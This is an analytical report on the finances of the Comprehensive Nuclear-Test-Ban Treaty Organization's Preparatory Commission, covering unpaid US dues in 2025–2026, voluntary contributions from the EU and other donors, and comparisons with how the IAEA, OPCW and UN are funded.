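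In the meantime the administration held back money from organisations it might decide to leave, according to *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2026), which is testimony to a House subcommittee. Schaefer, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports the review but criticises how the administration has carried it out. He says international organisations are used to late American payments, but "no payment at all is very disruptive". The review would explain why the Commission received only part of its money in 2025, though this is an inference from the timing.

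The administration also wanted to cut funding for international organisations in general. For fiscal 2026, it requested $263.8 million for the account that pays most American dues, 83% less than Congress had originally provided for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). *The US's tougher stance on multilateral formats* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, says that Congress eventually agreed to a cut of only around 10%.

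These figures don't show what happened to the Commission's money, because the State Department pays US dues to the Commission from a separate security assistance account. None of these analyses gives a sum for the Commission for fiscal 2026 or 2027. Schaefer names several bodies that the administration asked Congress to fund in 2026, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Commission is not one of them, but that may only be because its funding comes from the separate account.

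A request to Congress does not guarantee payment. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November 2026, largely because of the United States. The IAEA was also waiting for American money, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026). By March, according to PISM, the United States had paid the United Nations only $160 million of the $767 million it owed for 2026, although Congress had rejected the deepest cuts.

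### Did the United States leave the Commission?

On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. The Commission does not appear to have been among them. The strongest evidence is that the number of signatories rose by one when Tonga signed the treaty in July 2026, so no state had left. In September The Korea Times still counted the United States among the states that had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

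Koblentz (2026) reports in *U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine* that the list also included a centre in Kyiv that works to prevent the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Organisations left off the list were not guaranteed funding. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* treats the review as finished and expresses hope that the administration will now spend what Congress provides. Schaefer wrote three months later that the review was still dragging on. By his count, the administration had announced decisions on only about a quarter of the organisations that had received American money over the past decade, leaving the rest unsure where they stood.

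The Commission still had contact with Washington. Its Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, said in April 2026 that he had met State Department officials and would welcome a meeting with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to the Associated Press article *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

### What the missing money has done to the Commission

The effects were hard to see in 2025. The Secretariat grew from 312 to 325 people on fixed-term appointments, and the Commission committed more money to purchases and contracts than in 2024. It provided maintenance or other technical support at more than 130 stations and spent nearly all of its General Fund budget. An organisation desperately short of cash would probably have frozen recruitment and put off contracts.

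The Commission nevertheless spent $158 million in 2025 while collecting about $125 million of that year's dues, at $1.17 to the euro. Unpaid dues account for about $24 million of the $33 million gap. The Commission must have covered the gap with money it already held, such as funds for multiyear projects, and with late payments of older bills.

The CTBTO annual report does not give the year-end cash balance, so it is unclear how long the Commission could continue like this, but its other figures show the scale of the problem. The unpaid American dues for 2025, at $18 million to $24 million, are about twice the $9.9 million that members gave up from the cash surplus to help maintain the monitoring network. They are also close to the $23.5 million the Commission spent from its Capital Investment Fund that year.

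The missing US dues make the budget freeze and the backlog of station repairs harder to fix, because the next cash surplus will be smaller and the Secretariat can't safely sign a large contract that relies on money that may not arrive. But it would be unfair to blame the United States for the freeze itself or for the whole backlog.

The Commission was under greater financial pressure in 2026. The United States, China and Russia together owe about 45% of the budget, and in August none of them had paid in full. China and Russia will probably pay late, as before, but if the United States pays nothing for 2026, the Commission will have to find about $34 million elsewhere or cut its spending.

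The Commission is most likely to cut equipment replacement, since salaries and the running costs of stations are hard to reduce quickly. The harm would differ from that of the first default. In 2007 a quarter of the network was still to be built, so a shortage of money mainly delayed new stations. Most of the stations now exist and many are old, so postponing replacements risks losing data that the Commission already receives.

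Other governments have not followed the United States so far. The other nine largest payers all paid in full for 2025, and seven of them had also paid in full for 2026 by August. Together, the members other than the United States paid at least 95% of what they owed for 2025. This counts against the fear expressed in 2007 that one large defaulter would encourage others, although one year is a short test.

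The EU has responded by urging states in arrears to pay "without further delay", The Brussels Times reports. The newspaper's account does not name any debtor.

In 2025 the United States left more than half of its compulsory dues unpaid but still gave the Commission other support. The CTBTO lists it among the 13 states that made voluntary contributions that year, in money or in kind. Such contributions can be valuable, as with the repair of the hydroacoustic station off Diego Garcia, but they usually pay for a particular project, so the Secretariat can't rely on them for salaries and electricity bills.

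### Comparing the two episodes

The American debt is larger now in dollars, but it may be no larger as a share of the Commission's budget:

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| American dues for the year | $23.4 million (2007) | About $33.7 million (2026) |
| Total owed | $38.3 million (May 2007) | About $34 million to $58 million (August 2026) |
| Debt as a share of a year's budget | About 38% | About 23% to 39% |
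| Main cause | Low requests and appropriations | Probably payments held back during the review |
| President's position on nuclear testing | Kept the moratorium on testing | Has said he ordered tests "on an equal basis" |

The most important difference is probably the cause. In 2006 and 2007 Congress did not give the State Department enough money to pay the full dues. Once Congress provided more, the department passed it on within months. In 2025 and 2026 the administration has withheld money that Congress had already approved for other organisations. If it is treating the Commission the same way, Congress could provide the full dues and the Commission might still not receive them.

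The Bush administration also held money back, so the contrast is only partial. As of May 2007 it had released none of the $14.4 million for that fiscal year, and it sent only $10.0 million in June. But its total payments were limited mainly by how much Congress had provided.

Some Americans see withholding as a useful tool. Schaefer argues that it has been the most effective way to force the UN system to control its spending. His main example is a law under which the United States paid its UN arrears in return for lower dues and management reforms. That approach works only if the organisation is told what it has to change. The Bush administration had a specific objection to on-site inspections in 2002, but it is not clear what the Commission could do now to get the United States to pay.

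The current administration also has a reason to pay that the Bush administration lacked. It has accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny, so it has an interest in data from stations in and around those countries. Floyd has said the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. But the administration may doubt this, or may think, as officials did in 2007, that it will get the data without paying.

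If the Commission has to wait for a new president, as it did for the final settlement last time, it could wait much longer. The next president takes office in January 2029. At current rates, unpaid dues for 2026 through 2028 would total about $101 million, or two-thirds of a year's budget, on top of whatever is still owed for 2025.

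## What do voluntary contributions pay for?

Voluntary contributions mostly pay for particular projects, such as repairing a station, testing new detectors or training experts from poorer countries. They probably add only a few per cent to the Commission's budget in most years. There is no sign that donors have ever used them to cover another state's unpaid dues. They matter more now that the budget is frozen. In the CTBTO annual report for 2025, Executive Secretary Robert Floyd calls donors' support "increasingly critical".

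### Cash, equipment, staff and stations

The simplest voluntary contribution is cash. The European Union is one of the most regular donors. It is not a signatory and owes no dues, but its member states pay their own.

Some donors provide equipment. According to the CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025), Canada promised gamma radiation imagers, which show where radiation is coming from, for the 2026 inspection exercise in Namibia. It also promised money for temporary staff and transport, and South Korea is helping with the transport costs.

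Governments also provide and pay for "cost-free experts", who work for the Secretariat. In 2025 Australia, France, South Korea and Russia provided such experts or junior professional officers, who are earlier in their careers. Russia did so even though it had revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023.

Some governments contribute by running a station at their own expense, and these contributions are the hardest to count. For most types of station, the Commission normally pays a local operator, so a host government that covers the cost itself is making a voluntary contribution. At the end of 2025, the network had 183 certified stations of these types, but the Commission had contracts or similar arrangements with only 151 stations. At least 32 certified stations therefore had no such arrangement, and their hosts presumably pay to run most of them. The American stations are probably among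 them.

Auxiliary seismic stations are different, because a host that maintains one is only doing what the treaty requires. If another government or the EU pays for the maintenance, the gift benefits the host as much as it benefits the Commission.

### How donors tie money to a purpose

The EU's procedure is the best documented. The Council of the European Union, made up of member states' ministers, first adopts a decision that sets the amount and objectives and describes the projects in an annex. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then has six months to sign an agreement with the Preparatory Commission, or the decision lapses. The Council's *Council Decision on Union support for the activities of the Preparatory Commission* (2023) follows this pattern.

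The Secretariat carries out the projects and reports on them regularly, and the Council uses the reports to evaluate the work. EU budget rules govern the spending. The agreement also has to require the Preparatory Commission to publicise the EU's contribution in proportion to its size.

The money therefore has a fixed purpose and an end date, and the Secretariat can't use it to make up for late dues. Under the 2023 decision, the EU can finance this work only through an "extra-budgetary contribution", which is separate from the dues.

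Donors decide what to fund, but the Secretariat strongly influences what they are offered. It advertises opportunities to contribute and seeks money for projects that fit the Commission's goals. The annex to the 2023 decision is so detailed about software and data formats that the Secretariat's staff probably drafted much of it.

The members as a whole can also keep some control over whether the Commission uses a method that one donor paid for. Under a 2010 decision, the EU paid outside scientists to develop new analysis software, but the Secretariat had to present it to the Commission's members, who would consider whether to add it to the working system.

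### The EU's grants since 2006

The Council of the European Union's *Council Joint Action 2006/243/CFSP* (2006) provided the first EU grant, which paid for training. By 2023 the EU had adopted nine such decisions. In June 2026 the EU put its total contributions since 2006 at more than €36 million, or about $42 million at $1.17 to the euro. The United States owes about that much in dues over 15 months at the 2026 rate.

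The Council of the European Union's grants became much larger in 2010. *Council Joint Action 2008/588/CFSP* (2008) provided €2.3 million. *Council Decision 2010/461/CFSP* (2010) provided more than twice that amount, and *Council Decision 2012/699/CFSP* (2012) provided nearly as much as the 2010 decision.

| Decision | Amount | Main projects |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | €2,316,000 | Noble-gas detection, on-site inspection, training and technical help, including in Africa |
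| July 2010 | €5,280,000 | Auxiliary seismic stations, scientific research, help for countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, noble-gas equipment for inspectors |
| November 2012 | €5,185,028 | Auxiliary seismic stations, xenon measurements, technical help in several regions, the next inspection exercise |
| September 2023 | €6,285,929 | Auxiliary seismic stations, software, national data centres, experts from developing countries, outreach |

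These four total €19.1 million. The other five, adopted in 2006, 2007, 2015, 2018 and 2020, presumably account for most of the remaining €17 million.

The EU's voluntary contributions have paid for repairs to auxiliary seismic stations, but the EU refused to cover the stations' running costs. In 2010 developing countries hosted 36 of the certified auxiliary stations, many with equipment near the end of its life. The EU paid for visits to assess stations, then for repairs, training and replacement equipment, including backup power. It gave priority to stations that had stopped working properly or were close to doing so.

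The plan also included visits to the host governments to remind them of their treaty duties and encourage them to set up national support for the stations. The EU evidently hoped that these governments would take over supporting the stations. Thirteen years later it was still funding auxiliary stations, so that hope was too optimistic for at least some of them.

The annex to the 2023 decision, in the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2023/2064 del Consejo* (2023), sets a target for the selected stations: they should deliver at least 95% of their data, or as close to 100% as possible. The rest of the grant covers a wide range of work:

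- software that estimates how much radioactive xenon each sample would contain without a nuclear test
- better computer models of how the wind carries radioactive material, including how uncertain the results are
- 16 sets of servers and standard software for national data centres, the offices where signatories receive and analyse the Commission's data
- regional training courses, and French and Spanish translations of a model text for the draft inspection manual
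- outreach to young people, including lectures for future journalists and mentoring for women at the start of scientific careers

Some of this funding had clear results by the end of 2025. The CTBTO reports that EU and Italian money restored data from two auxiliary stations in Indonesia, which also help the country's tsunami warning system. Eight countries received data-centre equipment that year: Bangladesh, Eswatini, Gambia, Jamaica, Mexico, South Africa, Tunisia and Yemen. The mentoring programme took 40 women. The EU had planned 12 places and may not have paid for all 40.

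Yemen received equipment even though it was not on the Commission's lists of states that had paid any of their 2025 dues, so falling into arrears doesn't cut a state off from this kind of help. This makes sense if the aim is for every signatory to be able to read the data, since countries that can't pay their dues often can't afford servers either.

The EU also helps bring experts from developing countries to Vienna for Working Group B's meetings on verification. In August 2026 it said that its Council decisions were still financing the programme (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026), from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service). This support affects how the Commission is governed, because poorer members' participation depends partly on a grant that the EU has to keep renewing, and without it many of them would probably have no technical expert at these meetings.

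The latest grant will expire by March 2027 unless the Council extends it, because it runs for 36 months from the signing of the agreement and the EU had until March 2024 to sign. Of the decisions in force in 2025, only the 2023 one is for the Commission, according to the EEAS's *Annex to the 2025 Annual Progress Report*.

Gaps between grants are possible. The 2010 decision was originally due to expire by late July 2012, but the Council did not adopt the next one until 13 November.

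### Japan, France, China and other donors

Japan gave about $2.4 million in 2017, partly for a mobile system to detect radioactive noble gases. From 2018 the Commission used mobile equipment at Horonobe and Mutsu in northern Japan to measure ordinary levels of radioactive xenon in the region. A detector may pick up xenon from a reactor hundreds of kilometres away, so analysts need to know the normal levels before they can recognise a leak from a nuclear test.

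The gift was equivalent to less than a quarter of Japan's annual dues at the 2026 rate, but it paid for mobile detection. The treaty lists where the permanent stations go, whereas the Commission can move a mobile detector to wherever the readings are hardest to interpret. The EU's 2023 grant also pays for work on interpreting difficult readings, including the xenon readings at Japan's permanent station.

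In 2025, France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, donated DTK-QUALITY, a program that automatically checks the quality of station data so that operators can find faults. It also lent the Commission a SPALAX-NG, a new type of xenon detector. The Secretariat has installed it at its training centre near Vienna, where staff and station operators can learn to use it before the Commission installs the type across the network. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation, donated a program that checks the seismic network for weak performance and gaps.

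China pays for a research fellowship for young scholars, which the Commission has run since 2021 with the Center for Energy and Security Studies, a Moscow think tank. The fellows' 2026 papers (CTBTO 2026) include work by researchers from India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, none of which has signed the treaty. The fellowship is therefore a cheap way to reach people in countries where the Commission has few official contacts.

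One of the papers compares how China, Russia and the United States approach their commitments under the treaty, which could make the arrangement look awkward. But an American, a Russian and a Chinese researcher wrote it together, and the collection carries a notice that its views are not those of the Chinese government. The notice is a reasonable safeguard, although readers can't tell from it whether a donor influenced the choice of topics or fellows.

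The Commission's annual report for 2025 lists 13 states that gave money or help in kind: Australia, Austria, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It lists the EU separately. China and Russia are missing, although the Secretariat's summary of 2025 gifts mentions the Chinese fellowship and the Russian staff. Japan is in neither the report's list nor the summary. The report's list may leave out some kinds of help, so it is not a complete record of contributions.

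### How much is voluntary support worth?

The annual report names donors but gives no amounts, so it is impossible to work out from it what share of the 2025 budget they added. Figures for other years are partial and don't measure the same thing:

| Measure | Average or annual amount | Share of the Commission's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary income in the Commission's 2016 accounts | $0.7 million | 0.6% |
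| US special contributions, fiscal 2011 to 2016 | $4.7 million | About 4% |
| EU grant of 2023, spread over three years | €2.1 million | 1.6% |
| US help in kind, 2016 | $9 million | About 7% |

The share for the 2016 accounts is a percentage of assessed income. It looks too low, because Congress provided $2.0 million in special contributions for fiscal 2016 alone, almost three times what the Commission recorded from all donors. The accounts probably record some gifts in a different year from the one in which the donor approved them.

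Voluntary cash contributions made up roughly 6% of the budget in the early 2010s, when the United States and the EU were both giving generously, and an estimated 2% to 3% in the mid-2020s. The later estimate is based on the EU grant, the $1.0 million in special contributions that Congress provided for fiscal 2024, and a small allowance for other donors.

Help in kind could easily double these percentages, but nobody can value it precisely. The CEA's software may be worth much less or much more to the Commission than it cost to develop. A government may also lend an expert whom the Secretariat would not have hired.

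### What donors add and what they distort

The strongest argument for voluntary contributions is that they can start a project without agreement among all the members. A donor that wants to repair a station needs an arrangement with the Secretariat and the host country, but it doesn't have to persuade 187 other governments to raise their dues. Donors from six states helped fund the repair of the hydroacoustic station off Diego Garcia this way.

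Voluntary funding can be slow, though. EU governments have to approve each grant before anyone can negotiate the agreement, and the projects then take up to three years. The Secretariat still needs its own money to deal with urgent failures.

Gifts are also a good way to try new technology. Members lose little if a new detector or program performs badly, and a successful trial gives them evidence for spending dues on it. The loan of the French xenon detector is a sensible example, because the Secretariat can train people on it before committing to a large purchase.

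The drawbacks are greatest for maintenance. The Secretariat has to plan for decades of upkeep, while the latest EU grant lasts three years. A seismometer or server bought with a grant will still need repairs, and eventually replacement, after the grant ends. The EU has partly recognised this by including six follow-up visits and maintenance for data-centre equipment in its 2023 grant, but these also stop when the grant ends.

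Outside help may also weaken a host government's reason to budget for its own station. If a ministry expects the EU to replace broken equipment, it can spend its money on something else. But many of these governments have more pressing needs than seismic data, and without donors some stations would probably have stayed out of service. In 2025 the Secretariat gave members options for the next stage of sustainment, including what to do about auxiliary stations. The regular budget would be a more dependable source of money for their upkeep, but all members would then have to pay for it.

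Donors' priorities are a smaller problem than they might appear. Most of the 2023 grant's projects concern stations, software, data centres and training. The grant also covers a LinkedIn group for mentoring participants, which an ageing network arguably needs less than spare parts, but the outreach supports another of the Commission's tasks, persuading more states to sign and ratify. The requirement to publicise the EU's contribution could favour projects that are easy to publicise, but the detailed work on xenon and wind models suggests that it hasn't dominated the choice.

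Voluntary contributions benefit some countries more than others, partly by design. The 2010 grant offered technical help to countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, so developing countries elsewhere had to wait for later grants or find other donors. Dues pay for a programme that all members have approved, but a region that no donor favours can miss out on voluntary money.

### Has voluntary money replaced unpaid dues?

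The projects described in the EU's decisions and the Commission's account of its 2025 gifts add to the regular programme or support work that host countries are responsible for. Neither source describes a donor paying another state's arrears. A gift doesn't reduce the debt of a state that hasn't paid, and it doesn't count towards the donor's own dues either, as the American case shows.

The distinction between voluntary contributions and dues is less clear in practice. If donors pay to repair a cable, the Secretariat can spend the dues it would have needed for the repair on something else. The cash surplus that members gave up worked in much the same way. Voluntary money can therefore replace an increase in dues, or soften a shortfall, without formally paying any member's dues.

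The latest EU grant is far too small to fill the current gap. It is worth about $2.5 million a year at $1.17 to the euro, while the United States left an estimated $18 million to $24 million of its 2025 dues unpaid. Even if the EU allowed the Commission to spend the grant on anything, it would take seven to ten years of payments to cover those unpaid dues.

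## Are verification bodies under treaties in force paid more reliably?

They were not paid more reliably in 2025 and 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) work under treaties that bind their members, yet both ran short of money because large contributors did not pay on time. This suggests that the Preparatory Commission's payment troubles did not come mainly from its treaty not being in force.

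The IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and also works on nuclear safety and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The OPCW verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA's Statute has been in force since 1957 and the Convention since 1997. The United States has ratified both, so it can't argue that it is paying for a treaty it never accepted.

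### The OPCW runs out of reserves

On 23 November 2026, the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing, Deutsch reports for Reuters. TASS, the Russian state news agency, puts the missing sum at about €20 million in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The members had approved this budget on 25 November 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

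The United States owed most of the missing money. Greg Koblentz, an expert on biological and chemical weapons, told Reuters that it had paid 20% of its €17 million dues by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). That left about €13.6 million unpaid, or two-thirds of the gap. If Koblentz is right, the other 192 members had paid roughly 90% of what they owed. His figure comes from outside the OPCW, but Dallafior also told her staff that the "largest payer" had not paid in full.

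The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve. Dallafior asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December and review its plans for 2027. The pause covered deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

Voluntary contributions did not solve the problem. Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but only for particular purposes such as the Syria missions and training, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). The December pause included some of the work that donors help to fund. A donor can pay for an inspection trip, but the trip still depends on staff and offices funded by the regular budget.

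The State Department would not discuss the payments. On 24 November a spokesperson said the department valued both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of the OPCW's budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026).

### The IAEA's larger budget and similar trouble

Press accounts of the IAEA's budget are confusing. A Korea Times essay by two former officials says the United States and China provide 45% of the annual budget, then gives a figure of about $250 million. A summary printed with the essay treats that figure as the whole budget, but the whole budget is far larger.

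The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The agency has some other income, so it proposed to bill members slightly less, €377.9 million plus $61.1 million, or about $503 million in total at $1.17 to the euro. Forty-five per cent of this is about $226 million, so the essay's $250 million is probably a high estimate of what the two countries owe together.

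Nuclear verification is the largest item in the IAEA's budget, at €171.4 million, which is more than the Commission spends in total. The members froze the IAEA's budget, as they did the Commission's. The draft had allowed for inflation, but they cut it by 3.8% a year to keep the total at its 2025 level.

The IAEA was short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024 after its members responded. By November 2025 its head, Rafael Grossi, was again reporting serious difficulty paying its bills. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) says members' unpaid dues had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and calls the increase "unprecedented".

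In June 2026 Grossi warned that the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. The agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, according to the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid that year's dues.

The agency went from a cash shortage to sound finances and back between 2023 and 2026. Its legal basis did not change in that time, so legal force cannot explain those swings. It also cannot explain why the Commission's collection rate fell by about ten percentage points in 2025, when its treaty was no further from entry into force than the year before.

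### Collection rates side by side

Few of the available figures cover the same dates. The table includes the United Nations because its Charter is also in force and it divides its costs among its members in much the same way. A dash means the table's sources give no rate.

| Body | Founding treaty in force? | 2024 dues collected | 2025 dues collected | 2026 dues collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | No | 93–95% by 31 December | About 84% by 31 December | At most 77% by 23 August |
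| IAEA | Yes | – | Roughly 70%, or more if some of the debt was older | – |
| OPCW | Yes | – | – | About 75% by 23 November |
| United Nations, regular budget | Yes | – | Just over 75% by 1 December | – |

The IAEA rate is an estimate from the €124.2 million debt, which is apparently a year-end figure. The agency had collected about 70% of its 2025 dues if the whole debt was for that year, and more if some of it was left from earlier years. The United States alone could not account for the whole debt, because its 2025 bill was probably about €110 million.

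The UN estimate uses a figure from the UN's controller, which IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports. On 1 December 2025, members still owed $877 million of their dues for that year, when the annual budget was about $3.7 billion. Some may have paid in December.

The best comparison is for 2025, when the Commission appears to have collected a larger share of its dues than the IAEA. The 2026 figures are from dates too far apart to rank the bodies, and the Commission's 77% is only an upper limit.

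### The same payers fall behind everywhere

Sorting the evidence by payer shows a much clearer pattern than sorting it by treaty:

| Payer | Record with the Commission | Record under treaties in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than half of its 2025 dues unpaid; no payment listed for 2026 by August | About 80% of its 2026 OPCW dues unpaid in October; about $2.0 billion owed to the UN's regular budget in April 2026 |
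| China | 2025 dues paid in full; 2026 dues paid only in part by August | About $430 million owed to the UN's regular budget in July 2026 |
| Largest EU members | Germany, France and Italy paid in full for 2025 | All EU members had paid the IAEA in full for 2025 by that November |

The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) reports the American debt to the UN. The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026) reports China's debt and adds that China usually pays in instalments. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) gives the EU's record.

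The United States seems to have treated the Commission slightly better than the UN in 2025. It paid the Commission at least 29% of its dues, while The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had refused to pay the UN at all. The administration has much stronger complaints about the UN, so this difference is weak evidence of how it regards treaties not in force.

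Being useful to Washington has not guaranteed payment either. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified two leading nonproliferation agencies as advancing US national security.

Smaller states may behave differently. More than 150 of the UN's 193 members had paid in full for 2025, according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* (2026), compared with 104 of the Commission's 187. This is the best evidence that governments take dues more seriously when a treaty is in force. But they may also pay the UN more reliably because it does far more for most of them than the Commission does, and because a vote in its General Assembly is worth more.

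The IAEA is a fairer comparison, and its members pay about as reliably as the Commission's. More than half of IAEA members had not paid by June 2026, and 99 of the Commission's 187 members had not paid in full by late June 2024.

### Charging states that possess chemical weapons

The OPCW has a source of income that the Commission lacks. Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that possesses chemical weapons pays to destroy them. It also pays the OPCW's costs for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V has a similar rule for factories that made the weapons. Members share most other costs on an adjusted UN scale, as the Commission's members do.

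The principle is attractive because it puts the cost on the states that created the need for inspections. A country that never had chemical weapons doesn't have to pay for inspectors to watch the United States or Russia destroy theirs. The charge also grows with the work, so a state that declares a larger stockpile pays more to have it verified.

But an organisation that relied on this income would lose it once the declared weapons were destroyed. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, which left the OPCW with little to charge for under Article IV, although it still has to inspect chemical plants, investigate alleged attacks and keep its experts ready for the next case.

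Another weakness of charging by activity is that it works best when the state under inspection is rich and cooperative, as the United States was for most of its destruction programme. Syria is recovering from a long civil war, and its newly discovered weapons will be expensive to destroy. The OPCW is using voluntary contributions to help pay for its Syrian work instead of relying on Syria to cover the cost.

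Charging possessor states for inspections could not have prevented the 2026 crisis. The missing money was ordinary dues, and possessor states can pay inspection bills late too.

### The IAEA's formula for safeguards

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for verifying how states use nuclear material, including inspections. The agency divides its budget into safeguards and everything else, and it used to give many poorer members a large discount on the safeguards part. It calls these members "shielded" and has been phasing out their discount.

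The calculation for 2026, set out in IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), starts with a base rate for each member. The IAEA takes the UN scale but raises the top payer, the United States, from 22% to 25%. It leaves the 21 smallest payers at 0.001% and multiplies everyone else's UN rate by a coefficient:

coefficient = (100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.962

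The 99.965 is the sum of the UN rates of all IAEA members. China's UN rate of 20.004% falls to a base rate of about 19.2%. The Commission's adjustment instead raises every signatory's rate by about 2.5%.

Each member pays its base rate on the €266.6 million non-safeguards part, counting one dollar as one euro. For the €172.4 million safeguards part, the IAEA puts its 180 members into groups:

| Group | Members | Rate for safeguards |
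|---|---|---|
| Mostly newer members, plus three that have lost their discount | 26 | Base rate |
| Shielded, categories 2 and 3 | 122, together with category 4 | Base rate, since their discounts have ended |
| Shielded, category 4 | Included in the 122 | 88% of the base rate |
| Unshielded | 32 | Base rate plus a share of what category 4 does not pay |

The extra charge for unshielded members is now small. If category 4 had a combined base rate of 10% and the unshielded members had 65%, each unshielded member's safeguards bill would rise by 12% × 10 ÷ 65, or about 1.8%. The last discount runs for 25 years. If it began in 2008, as those for categories 2 and 3 apparently did, it should end after 2032.

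The formula has made safeguards cheaper for poorer states, which probably helped them accept the system. Under it, a country with many reactors under inspection pays the same as one with none if their base rates are equal. The formula has also made the IAEA more dependent on its largest payer than the Commission is, since the United States owes at least 25% of the IAEA's safeguards dues and about 22.6% of the Commission's.

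### Reserves for late payments

A working capital fund is a reserve that lets an organisation pay salaries and suppliers while it waits for dues. IAEA members pay advances into the agency's fund, and they must pay both the advances and their dues within 30 days of a request or by the first day of the financial year, whichever is later. The fund works well if everyone pays eventually, because late payments refill it.

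A reserve works badly when a large payer doesn't pay. The OPCW's €8 million reserve covered about five weeks of its budget, while the gap in November was about €20 million. The reserve gave the staff some extra time but could not replace the missing income, and it will be empty at the start of 2027 unless members pay what they owe or refill it.

The IAEA's shortage also led members to reconsider the size of its working capital fund. In November 2025 the EU was expecting a proposal from Grossi on the fund, to discuss alongside the updated budget for 2027. A larger fund would help, but members would have to put more money into it, and the reliable payers would probably do so first.

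The UN normally returns unspent money to its members, even if some of it never arrived because members had not paid. Secretary-General António Guterres complained that the UN was "expected to give back cash that does not exist". In June 2026 a senior official warned that the regular budget's cash would last only until mid-August (United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*). The General Assembly suspended the returns on 30 June for a four-year trial. The Commission must also return surpluses to its members, so a similar change might help it keep some cash during a shortage.

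### The two-year voting rule

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach two years' dues. The test-ban treaty would apply the same rule once it enters into force, and the IAEA and the OPCW have nearly identical rules.

Under the rule, a state with a fairly small debt can lose its vote while one with a much larger debt keeps it. In January 2026 Venezuela had no vote because of a $38 million debt, while the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion and kept its vote. About $760 million of the American debt was the new bill for 2026. The remaining $1.4 billion was less than two years' dues of roughly $1.6 billion. This comparison is only a rough check, because the UN also counts peacekeeping dues.

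A large contributor can do serious damage before it owes enough to lose its vote. For the United States at the OPCW, that threshold is about €34 million, but the organisation had used up its reserve and planned to pause operations when the American debt was less than half that.

Still, the threat of losing a vote seems to have some effect. The United States was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly in the late 1990s, when Congress passed a law agreeing to pay the country's UN arrears in exchange for reforms and lower dues. According to the Korea Times essay, the IAEA's version of the rule has so far deterred long defaults. The American case is only partly encouraging, though, because the debtor got a discount and the other members had to pay more.

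Something similar may be happening now. In July 2026 the State Department reportedly told Congress it planned to pay the UN $725 million. If all of it goes to the regular budget, the debt recorded in April would fall to about $1.3 billion, below the two-year limit for the start of 2027. Without a payment, it would be well above the limit. The plan is consistent with the US trying to keep its vote while paying as little as possible, but this may be a coincidence.

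Grossi accepts that dues are an obligation, but in August 2026 he said he did not find American withholding "illogical", because the United States pays so much and dislikes how the UN works (TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*). He was running for UN secretary-general, so he had a reason to be polite to Washington. He also said that the other large contributors would not offer to cover the American share, and he was probably right.

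### Why the comparison cannot isolate legal force

The evidence suggests that entry into force alone would not make the Commission's income secure. The OPCW has a binding treaty and nearly universal membership, and it still had to plan a halt to operations.

This comparison is too limited to show that legal force makes no difference. It covers only three verification bodies, and the United States is the largest payer in all of them. If the United States withholds money from many international organisations at once, that could hide any benefit a binding treaty normally brings. The IAEA and the OPCW might have lost even more money without binding treaties.

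The bodies differ in other ways. The IAEA helps many members with medicine, farming and nuclear power, which gives them a reason to pay unrelated to verification. The OPCW's budget is smaller than the Commission's, so the same percentage shortfall leaves it with less money for fixed costs. The United States also pays them from different accounts.

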